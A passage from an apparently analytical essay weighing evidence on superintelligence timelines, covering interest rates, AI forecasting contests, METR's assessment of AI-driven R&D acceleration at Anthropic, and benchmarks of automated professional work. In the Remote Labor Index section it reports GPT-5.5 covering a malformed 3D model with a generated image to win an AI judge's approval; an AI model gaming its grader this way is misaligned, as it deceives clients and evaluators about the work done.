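Here *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is impatience, *g* is consumption growth, *θ* measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, and *δ* is the yearly chance of dying in a catastrophe. With *ρ* at 1%, *θ* at 1, growth at 2% and no catastrophe, the rate is 3%. If growth rises to 30%, the rate rises to 31%.

In 2025 the US government could borrow for 30 years at roughly 2.5% above inflation, a rate that was unremarkable in the 2000s. The rate had been below zero in 2021, but central banks and government deficits can explain much of the rise. So investors as a group don't seem to expect explosive growth.

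They might still think it quite possible, because a minority chance raises long-term rates surprisingly little. Suppose a bond pays out once, in 30 years, and the real rate stays at 2% in a normal world but jumps to 20% after ten years in an explosive one. The bond's price today is the average of its values in the two worlds, weighted by their probabilities. A 10% chance of the explosive world raises the yield only from 2% to 2.3%. A 20% chance raises it to 2.7%, and a 50% chance to 4.3%. Actual rates are hard to reconcile with a 50% chance of an explosion in the 2030s, but they can't be used to tell whether someone puts the chance at 5% or 20%.

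The catastrophe half of the argument is even weaker. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert in LEAP's ninth wave gave a 5% chance that, if progress is rapid, AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2050. Spread over 24 years, this is about 0.2% a year. Even if all investors believed this forecast and expected to die in such a catastrophe, the effect on interest rates would be too small to notice.

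There are also objections to the theory. Some people who expect AI to take their jobs, and the gains to go to the owners of capital, will save more, which pushes interest rates down. People who expect explosive growth can't easily borrow against it, because banks require collateral. And bond traders may not have thought much about superintelligence. If they haven't, interest rates aren't evidence either way about whether it will arrive soon.

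Technology companies are behaving differently from bondholders. By the count Sarma and colleagues use, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta were investing more than $300 billion a year in AI infrastructure, far more than in any earlier AI boom. But some of the largest investors are also the most vocal forecasters, so their spending doesn't independently confirm the dates they predict. A company may also invest because it would be ruined if a rival built superintelligence first, and this can be worth doing even if the chance of that happening is 10%.

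### Asking the machines

AI systems now forecast ordinary questions about as well as skilled humans, which makes it tempting to ask them when superintelligence will arrive. The best-known measurement is the Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench. Software generates some of its questions from data such as share prices and Wikipedia statistics, and others come from prediction markets and concern one-off events. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that human superforecasters still had a modest lead in October 2025. By July 2026, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from them, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

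The institute last collected superforecasts in 2024, and it estimates statistically how the same people would have done on today's questions. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the AI systems keep improving while the human baseline stays fixed. The institute admits that its estimate becomes less reliable with time.

Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, found a different weakness. On market questions, ForecastBench gives each entrant the current market price. Of the entrants with enough settled questions to judge, 442 had done worse than that price by 11 August, and none had reliably beaten it. A program that copied the price would have outperformed nearly all of them. The human superforecasters hadn't reliably beaten the price either.

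Live competition gives cleaner evidence. On 5 September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest with hundreds of entrants, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* in the Hindustan Times. The contest is short and luck plays a part, but together with ForecastBench it is strong evidence that AIs roughly match top human forecasters.

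Much of AI forecasters' advantage comes from thorough research. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026) reports that an agent from the company Preseen read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one Metaculus question, and that agents like it can do a week of a person's research in half an hour. This helps when the answer depends on recorded facts or on how often similar things have happened, but there are no past cases of superintelligence to count.

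Forecasts on distant questions also can't be checked for years. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander reports asking two of these systems for the chance that Americans will catch half as many colds by 2040. One gave 7%, the other 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. These forecasts are strikingly close, but nobody can check them against the outcome until 2040. One system's forecast also explicitly assumed no acceleration from transformative AI, which a forecaster of superintelligence would need to estimate.

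Governments mostly need conditional forecasts, such as when superintelligence will arrive *if* Congress passes a law to slow it down. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), the institute found about a year ago that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, and its experts think these systems still trail the top superforecasters. Even a good conditional forecast could mislead Congress. Legislators are most likely to pass such a law if AI is advancing alarmingly fast, so superintelligence might arrive earlier in scenarios with the law than in those without it, even if the law always delays it. To find out whether AI can tell cause from coincidence, the institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and watch what happens.

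AI forecasters have also been poor at predicting AI progress. According to Alexander, in the summer of 2026 the top human and AI forecasters put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize problem that year at 5%, and AI solved one in September.

### What agreement would prove

The sources don't agree on a date:

| Source | Forecast made | What has to happen | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 |
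| AI Impacts | 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | Most of an expert panel agrees that AI outperforms strong professionals at nearly all desk work | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Metaculus | Mid-2026 | One system passes tests of conversation, knowledge, programming and robotics | November 2030 |
| Metaculus | Mid-2026 | Superintelligence | 28 months after weak AGI |

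Forecasts agree much more about direction than about dates. Todd (2025) looked at five groups of experts and found that all of them had shortened their estimates in recent years. Sarma and colleagues think this agreement strengthens the case for earlier dates, because the methods are independent.

That seems too generous, because researchers, panelists and Metaculus users draw on much of the same information, as the best-known individual forecasters do. When *n* forecasts have errors with an average correlation of *c*, averaging them is only as good as averaging

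*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*c*]

independent ones. Six sources with a correlation of 0.6 are worth one and a half. Nobody has measured the correlation for AGI forecasts, and nobody can until some of them come due.

The agreement among forecasters still shows that salespeople and eccentrics aren't the only ones who take early dates seriously. Even the cautious LEAP panel's forecasts imply roughly a one-in-five chance of AGI by 2039, and Metaculus users gave a one-in-four chance by March 2028. But agreement can't show that these probabilities are right. Researchers, superforecasters and AI systems all thought a solution to a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics was very unlikely in 2026, and that consensus has just failed.

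The table's dates for AI's abilities may well be too late, since recent forecasts have mostly missed in that direction. But Todd, who documents those misses, also notes that most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and were right. So a correction to the forecasts of what AI can do shouldn't automatically apply to forecasts of how much work it will take over.

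## Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

Most of the case for superintelligence before 2030 depends on whether AI is making AI research faster. Take again a lab that needs a year to build each generation of AI and is five generations away from superintelligence. At that pace, it gets there at the end of 2031. If its research has just doubled in speed and stays there, it gets there in mid-2029. If each generation also speeds up work on the next, it could get there well before mid-2029. We can't learn from surveys or markets which of these is happening, because most of the evidence is inside a few companies.

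In the proposed feedback loop, a lab combines research labour, from people and AI, with computing power for experiments to build a better model. That model then supplies more and better labour for the next round. Some economic models predict that automated research could compress many years of progress into months, according to METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025).

A shortage of computing power could weaken the loop, because ten times as many researchers sharing the same chips can't run ten times as many experiments. Economists often model production of this kind with the formula

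*R* = *L*ᵃ × *C*¹⁻ᵃ

Here *R* is research output, *L* is labour, *C* is computing power, and *a* measures how much labour matters, on a scale from 0 to 1. If *a* is 0.5 and the lab's computing power stays the same, doubling the labour raises output by only 41%. To do research 1.7 times as fast, the lab would need 2.9 times the labour.

Human judgement could also be a limit, because somebody has to choose which experiments get the chips, and extra labour helps little if AI chooses badly. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so the loop sustains itself only if better AI speeds up research more than the growing difficulty slows it down. Ramez Naam calculates that the loop is five to ten times too weak to meet this condition. AI could therefore be speeding up research a great deal without setting off an intelligence explosion.

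### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which the nonprofit evaluator METR published on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

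METR measured the pace of Anthropic's progress with AECI, the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Taking all its evidence together, METR judged that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

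Bot Mutiny reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under different reasonable choices of analysis, and 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. To explain the drop, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

METR then estimated how much of the acceleration AI had caused. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. It thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, but guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration today. This figure is much less certain than the first, because nobody can observe how Anthropic would have progressed without AI. The company has also been hiring quickly, which may explain some of the extra progress.

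Nearly all of AI's contribution so far has been to assist human researchers. METR found that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life". Anthropic's chronology of its work places autonomous agents in the present, but gives only "20XX?" as the date for the stage at which models build and train their successors.

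Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give rivals "a roadmap". That is a fair reason, but Anthropic also has a commercial interest in withholding the information.

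Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the redactions mean that METR has a stronger case than it could publish. He may be right, but METR also wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together. The redactions are therefore a reason to be less certain in both directions. METR disclosed two other problems. Anthropic called off a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities, and one member of METR's team had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it.

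Some of METR's criticism was unwelcome to Anthropic, which suggests that access had not made METR timid. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. METR also said that the public version of Anthropic's report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

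### How much of the speed-up comes from AI alone

Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project published new forecasts based largely on it. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI by itself now makes progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be.

METR's two figures do lead to about that number. If the causes of a doubling multiply together and AI accounts for 80% of it, AI alone contributes a factor of 2 to the power 0.8, or 1.74. Crediting AI with 80% of the added speed instead gives 1 + 0.8 × 1, or 1.8. With the benchmark estimate of 1.9 rather than the rounded 2, the two methods give 1.67 and 1.72, so the choice of method makes little difference.

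The result depends much more on the inputs. If AI's share stays at 80%, METR's plausible range of 1.3 to 3 implies that AI speeds up research by a factor of 1.2 to 2.4. The estimate of 1.4 that includes all developers gives 1.3. If AI's share is, say, 55%, a doubling gives only about 1.5. A speed-up of 1.2 would be useful to Anthropic but unremarkable to everyone else. A speed-up of 2.4 would mean that AI already contributes more to the company's research than all its other advantages combined.

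### The forecasts of November 2026

Lifland and colleagues used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive.

| Method | Date | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste, its skill at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 | Automation brings no further acceleration |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 | Staff judge their own productivity well |
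| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 | Automation brings no further acceleration |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 | For July, AI gave no meaningful help a year ago |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | Some time in 2027 | Better software can keep progress accelerating without more chips |
| The Project's own model, keeping only simulated futures with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) | METR's figure is about right |

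The Project's own model gives a later date when it is limited to futures in which AI's speed-up of AI research was 1.2 in May 2026, because that excludes many of the futures in which AI's contribution was growing fastest.

After weighing these results, all the forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They give a 35–65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI, which could automate all white-collar work, will arrive before 2028. Lifland and colleagues also calculate that AI's effect on research is five months ahead of the schedule in the scenario *AI 2027*.

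The agreement among the methods is weaker evidence than it appears, because most of them extend trends measured at Anthropic. If the past year was unusual there, those methods will all be wrong. They also assume that the last part of automation is no harder than the part before it, whereas software often handles the routine cases soon and takes years to handle the rest.

Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the forecasters' model, Kokotajlo's, gave a chance of under 4% that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of at least 1.7 by November. Since that seems to have happened, either the model or the measurement is wrong.

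A small calculation shows how much depends on the answer. Suppose METR would report a figure this high 60% of the time if AI's speed-up were really 1.7 or more, and 15% of the time if it were lower. Someone who started with a 4% chance of such a speed-up should now believe in it with a probability of

(0.04 × 0.6) / (0.04 × 0.6 + 0.96 × 0.15) = 14%.

Someone who started at 30% should be at 63%. The Project got its median of February 2027 by accepting the speed-up outright, which makes sense only if the old 4% was badly wrong.

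AI was probably already speeding up AI research before METR's report. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* says that Anthropic's documentation for Opus 5.5 had put the overall acceleration at a factor of 1.5 or more six weeks earlier, and that the figure for Haiku 5.5 was about 1.7. Mowshowitz thinks people who changed their minds dramatically in November should have done so months earlier. But Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, and METR's own team had not expected much acceleration either.

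### Updating or instability

The Project has moved its dates both later and earlier. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) presented 2027 as the most likely year, with medians somewhat later. In December 2025 Kokotajlo wrote that things were going "somewhat slower" than in the scenario and gave a new date of around 2030, while the Project's model put superintelligence in 2034, according to The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'*. By August 2026 Kokotajlo gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, and the whole group now says 2027.

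People who change their dates this often may still know something. A forecast that never moved would be worse, since it would mean that nothing in 18 months of rapid change had counted as evidence. Moving a date later and then earlier is also reasonable, because forecasters who could predict the direction of their next revision should already have made it. A steady drift in one direction, like the one among researchers surveyed by AI Impacts between 2022 and 2023, would be more suspicious if it continued.

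But a good forecaster's probabilities should swing only so much. Someone who gives events a 20% chance should later raise that to 50% for at most 40% of them. If they raised it for more, and half of those events then occurred, the original 20% would have been too low. One large jump is well within this limit, but the Project couldn't make many and still claim that its earlier probabilities were well judged.

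The Project moved its dates later when progress in 2025 fell behind the scenario and earlier when METR reported an acceleration, and it published both changes. That is sound practice, but Lifland and colleagues looked for the fault in their model and reached no strong conclusions. They are now forecasting partly with a model that they know failed and haven't repaired, so the new dates are better seen as the judgement of well-informed people than as the output of a tested method.

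### Whether staff know how productive they are

In October, Anthropic employees using the company's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. A few months earlier, they had reported about half that with Mythos 5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR considered these answers very weak evidence because they came from informal Slack polls that people answered with little effort.

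METR has good reason to be cautious. In early 2025 it ran a randomised trial in which 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks, some with AI and some without. They believed AI had cut their time by 20%, but they had taken 19% longer with it, according to the abstract reproduced in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. The tools of 2026 are far better, so the slowdown is out of date, but people may still misjudge how AI affects their speed.

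Nobody has managed to repeat the trial cleanly. When METR (2026) tried, some programmers withheld the tasks on which AI would save the most time, because they dreaded doing them by hand. One said "my head's going to explode" if too much work had to be done without AI. Leaving out those tasks makes AI look less useful than it is. The best-known evidence against self-reports has therefore become hard to update when people most need it.

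Surveys outside Anthropic give much lower figures. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, respondents said AI had raised the value of their work by a median factor of 1.4 to 2, although they thought it made them three times as fast. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered the trial.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, estimated the speedup from the amount of code produced. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Assuming that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, Kwa (2026) concludes that coding agents alone must have more than doubled what a researcher gets done. Others at METR disagree with him. The assumption is questionable because AI can write a long program where a person would have written a short one, and researchers who can get code with little effort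 will ask for things that weren't worth building before.

Greater personal productivity also doesn't speed up the company by the same factor. For a given speed-up in overall progress, an explosion is more plausible if Anthropic's employees are overstating their own productivity gains. Suppose that staff are 12 times as productive with AI and that overall progress is 1.7 times as fast. In the formula for research output, *a* is then only 0.21, so labour matters little and computing power matters a lot. Tripling the old pace would take staff who are about 170 times as productive as they would be without AI. If they are really only three times as productive and overall progress is still 1.7 times as fast, *a* is 0.48, and a tenfold gain would be enough to triple the pace.

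The formula is crude because it assumes a fixed number of chips and ignores the possibility that AI will choose better experiments, which would make each chip more productive. But it shows that one can't take the twelvefold figure at face value and also expect further labour to have large effects.

### A short trend at one company

Benchmark scores avoid the problem of self-reporting but have other problems. Each degree on a thermometer represents the same change in temperature, but Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability* that no scale of AI ability has equal units like this. If the best model scores 100 one year, 110 the next and 130 the year after, the annual gain seems to have doubled. But if each point above 110 represents half as much ability as a point below it, progress hasn't accelerated.

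Lewis is right that "twice as fast" has meaning only relative to a particular measure, but the acceleration may still be real. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures in April and found strong evidence of acceleration in three of them. An artefact of one measure would be unlikely to show up in the others.

Epoch AI's explanation gives the forecasters less support. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, and it credits reasoning models, which learn to work through a problem before answering. The change came at about the time labs were putting more effort into reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks. AI contributed little to research then, so a new method can nearly double the pace of progress by itself, and progress may continue at the higher speed without a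 feedback loop. Anthropic's acceleration since October 2025 might be a second increase of this kind.

METR's guess of 80% is evidence against that interpretation but doesn't rule it out. Only a handful of important models come out in a year, and a single unusually good one can change the slope. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd looked at the jump that came with Mythos Preview in the spring and judged that AI was making researchers more productive, but probably not by enough to explain the jump.

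METR lists several reasons why it may have overestimated the acceleration. AECI concentrates on tasks with checkable answers, and Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast. METR may also have underestimated the acceleration, because some growth rates had recently risen again and AECI has sometimes lagged behind models' real-world effects.

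### Computing power

On 4 December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published evidence that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that many took far fewer, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

Kaplan was answering a proposal from OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki to limit how well models predict text after pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training. The measure is the loss, which, like perplexity, is lower for better predictions. Kaplan showed that models with nearly identical losses can differ greatly in ability:

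| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicts text best of the four but ranks third in ability, mostly because of reinforcement learning, which made o3 much more capable without improving its predictions. Anthropic has an interest in the argument, since it would prefer other limits to the one its rival suggested, but the comparison is hard to dismiss.

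Kaplan's figures remove one obstacle to the feedback loop. If progress had required ever larger training runs, even brilliant automated researchers would have had to wait for new data centres. They can apparently achieve a lot with the existing ones. But they still need chips to find better algorithms, because most ideas fail and a lab learns this only by trying them. Even when the final training run is small, the experiments that led to it can have used a lot of computing power.

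METR looked for this limit and found no sign that a shortage of compute, data or algorithmic ideas would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It isn't confident in that conclusion, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more, and Anthropic redacted the analysis. Twelve months is long enough for the forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, but too short to show much about whether that researcher could then build a superintelligence without far more chips.

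Kaplan's figures are also consistent with a more sceptical reading. Reinforcement learning works best on tasks where a computer can mark the answers, and AECI consists largely of such tasks. If much of the recent gain comes from training on them, the models' ability to choose research directions may be improving more slowly than their scores suggest.

### Other labs and unreleased models

OpenAI, like Anthropic, has reported a speed-up. According to therandomarchivist's *2027*, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement in November. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework defined "High" as giving every researcher about as much help as a very good mid-career engineer would. That is a high standard for an assistant but well below a superhuman AI researcher, which could do the research without human researchers.

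Google co-founder Sergey Brin said in October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI [recursive self-improvement] treadmill". Two weeks later its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that AI was already helping Google train and release models faster, therandomarchivist reports. These statements make it less likely that METR's finding is unique to Anthropic. They don't show how large the effect is, and no outsider has measured it at Google or OpenAI as METR did at Anthropic.

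Much of the acceleration is visible only in models that the public can't use. METR's figure of 1.9 is higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 documentation because METR included newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express lists three of them, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4 and whose training finished between July and October. thezvi notes that with public models alone, one could still argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the underlying rate hadn't changed.

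According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on AECI, or about a month of progress. But on a test of whether it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. Mowshowitz guesses that the company trained it for internal work rather than for general skills. If so, a lab's ability to automate research could be more advanced than the index outsiders use to track it suggests.

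Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, adds that AI companies can run their models with about 10,000 times as much compute as ordinary users. An outsider who finds the public version unimpressive may be testing a weaker model with far less compute. This is a good reason to distrust confident scepticism based on personal experience, but it doesn't support any particular date, because people can attribute almost anything to a model they haven't seen. METR did see some of these models' results, and its central estimate already includes them, so rumours about the models shouldn't change the forecast again.

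### What 2027 could settle

Mowshowitz puts the odds of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, which is a reasonable reading of this evidence. He warns that when growth is self-reinforcing, a small error in the estimated rate can shift the predicted date a long way. He concludes that it is equally bad for a plan to depend on events happening in 2027 or on their not happening then.

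Several observations over the coming year would help to decide between the Project's forecast and a slower one:

- **The pace itself.** If a loop is operating, AI's contribution should keep growing, and a repeat of METR's study in the summer should find progress at perhaps three times the old rate. If it again finds about two, the acceleration was probably a single step.
- **Who leads the research.** Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026 and took some part in more than 90%, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). Todd's extrapolation has it leading the company's research by the middle of 2027 and close to full automation by December. A share still below 40% in July would count heavily against that.
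- **Work without supervision.** An AI would have to find a major improvement to model training by itself, and then do it again. One success could be luck, and companies will be quick to announce it.
- **Hiring.** A company that has a superhuman AI researcher shouldn't need to compete for human ones. It might keep some to supervise the machines, but if the labs are still offering fortunes to scientists at the end of 2027, they don't believe they have reached the milestone.

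The earliest forecast date is February 2027, the median from the Project's own model for the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher. If none exists by then, that will prove little, because a median leaves half the probability for later. If none exists by the end of 2028 and nobody has slowed the loop down, the forecasters will have been clearly wrong about how fast it works.

That condition may make the test inconclusive. The forecasters want an industry-wide pause, and their AI 2040 proposal would delay superintelligence by more than a decade. If the labs do slow down, an uneventful 2027 will be consistent with both views. A lab could also reach the milestone and keep the system for its own use. Outsiders would then learn of it only if evaluators were inside the company and free to publish their findings.

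## From capable systems to automated work and decisions

A superhuman AI researcher could exist inside one company for a year while insurers, hospitals and tax offices carried on as before. To take over ordinary work, AI has to do whole jobs to a standard that customers accept, and employers have to reorganise around it. Automating decisions also requires someone with the right to make them to give up that right.

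### Tests built on paid work

Most benchmarks consist of exam questions, but the Remote Labor Index uses 240 projects that freelancers had already done for paying clients. One client wanted a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company, and another wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent gets the same brief and files, and three human reviewers compare its work with the freelancer's. The agent's work passes if most of them think a reasonable client would find it at least as good.

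When the index launched in late 2025, the best agent passed on 2.5% of the projects. By the summer of 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 passed on 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. That is fast progress, and newer models would probably do better. But Fable 5 still failed about five in six projects. It had a budget of $150 per project, and if it spent the full amount every time, each acceptable result would cost about $950, compared with an average price of $633 for the human's work. The client would also have to pick out the acceptable results.

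Models look much better on OpenAI's GDPval. Epoch AI explains that its 1,320 tasks come from 44 mostly digital occupations and produce documents, spreadsheets and presentations. An expert in the field ranks the model's work against a professional's without knowing which is which. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 won or tied 70.9% of these comparisons, a result that Arora (2025) examines in detail in *GDPVAL*. That score is a year old, and OpenAI says in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that its newest models produce better professional work.

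GPT-5.2 also took the Remote Labor Index, where its work was acceptable for 2.5% of projects. This doesn't conflict with its GDPval result. GDPval tasks aren't trivial, since they take a professional seven hours on average, but a model trained on text can produce a report far more easily than a building plan that matches a 3D model of the building. Whether AI seems to match professionals at most of their work or at hardly any of it depends on which tasks are tested.

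A third test, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, falls between the two. It covers 122 long professional workflows whose outcomes can be verified. The best model, Gemini 4 Carbon, passed 45.9% of them, and the next four models scored within about four points of it.

The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing its human reviewers with an AI judge, which passed GPT-5.5 on 17.9% of projects, compared with 6.25% for the human reviewers. One deliverable shows how this can happen. GPT-5.5 built a malformed 3D model of a bathroom, then used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of the finished room. A judge has to open the 3D file to catch this, and AI agents are still poor at using such software. High scores from automated grading therefore deserve some suspicion.

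Forecasters often measure AI by the length of the tasks it can complete, as METR does for software. But on the Remote Labor Index, the agents' success rate doesn't fall as projects get longer. They fail at some jobs that a professional does quickly, such as transcribing music, and finish in minutes some that take a professional much longer. So one can't extend METR's trend from programming to all white-collar work to predict when that work will be automated.

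Even a score of 100% would not mean that all labour had been automated, because the index leaves out physical work, projects that need contact with the client, and projects whose results take months to judge. These make up much of an ordinary employee's work.

### The slow tenth

The parts of a job that AI can't do matter more than their size suggests. Suppose an insurance claim takes 100 minutes of work. Reading the file, calculating the payment and writing the letters take 90, and AI does all this 100 times faster, in 0.9 minutes. A person still spends ten minutes talking to the claimant and signing off. The claim now takes 10.9 minutes, so the whole process runs about nine times faster. In general, if people keep a share *h* of the work and AI does the rest *s* times faster, the speed-up is

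1 / [*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*].

When *h* is 10%, even infinitely fast AI can speed up the work by at most a factor of ten, a limit computer scientists call Amdahl's law. If the person also spends ten minutes checking the AI's work, the factor drops to 4.8.

This calculation should trouble both camps. A ninefold speed-up would transform an insurer, even though AI never did the whole job. But an insurer that expected a factor of 100 would be disappointed, and further gains would depend almost entirely on the tenth of the work that people still do. Those people might also become more valuable, since everything else waits for them.

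The same reasoning applies to a whole economy. *From AI boom to economic bust* (2026), an opinion piece from Oxford in The Korea Times, points out that manufacturing, law and banking make up roughly 20% of the American and British economies, so doubling productivity there would raise total output by only 20%. The arithmetic is right, but the estimate assumes that AI does not raise productivity in the other 80%, which includes retail, software and education.

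Anthropic's economists tried to separate AI's ability from its adoption by modelling three versions of the US economy in 2030, which Financial Express' *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?* describes. In the middle one, AI can do half of all knowledge work but firms don't use it for everything it could do, and GDP is 8.3% higher than it would be without AI. In the extreme one, AI improves itself, does nearly all knowledge work and spreads very quickly, and GDP is 32.4% higher. The company presents these as scenarios and doesn't forecast which will happen. Even a leading AI developer has to assume both extraordinary ability and extraordinary adoption to get explosive economic growth by 2030.

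### How much firms use AI

Surveys of AI adoption give very different results. The US Census Bureau asks employers whether they used AI in any business function in the last two weeks, and *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) averages the Bureau's recent results by firm size. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Goldman Sachs surveyed graduates of its own training programme for small businesses, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026).

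| Source | Who answered | Share using AI | Depth or effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, via Willison | US employers, autumn 2026 | 41% of firms with 250 or more staff; 21–24% of those with under 50 | Not asked in this question |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Nearly 6,000 executives | 69% | Nine in ten report no effect on jobs or productivity in three years |
| Goldman Sachs, via The Tribune | 2,473 small-business owners, August 2026 | 86% | 15% have fully integrated it; 84% of users report no change in staff |

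The Census figure is the best guide to the typical American employer because the bureau doesn't pick firms for their ambition, whereas the owners in Goldman's survey had signed up for a business course. But changes to the Census question make its results harder to compare over time. The bureau broadened the question in November 2025, which made adoption appear to jump. Since 19 October 2026 it has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI", to comply with Trump's order, and that term covers uses as ordinary as writing invoices with a chatbot.

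The surveys agree much more closely on how heavily AI is used. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, executives who said they used AI did so for an average of 1.5 hours a week. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) describes adoption among US firms as widespread but shallow, and reports that measured gains lag behind the ones executives perceive. Federal Reserve economists similarly concluded in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) that most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

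A few firms may have gone much further than the averages suggest. The economist Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, divides companies into those that have barely started using AI, those that lose productivity while they experiment, and perhaps 10% that have worked out how to gain a lot, according to 冯 (2026), in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*. If he is right, the others could copy methods that already work, and adoption might speed up without better AI. But the executives Yotzov and colleagues surveyed expect modest changes over the next three years, with productivity rising 1.4% and jobs falling 0.7%.

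### Jobs and output

The United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, some 1.5 million fewer than if pre-pandemic growth had continued. The figure comes from the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which study the labour market, and is cited in *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The shortfall comes mostly from reduced hiring rather than layoffs. In industries that use AI heavily, the entry-level share of advertised jobs has fallen.

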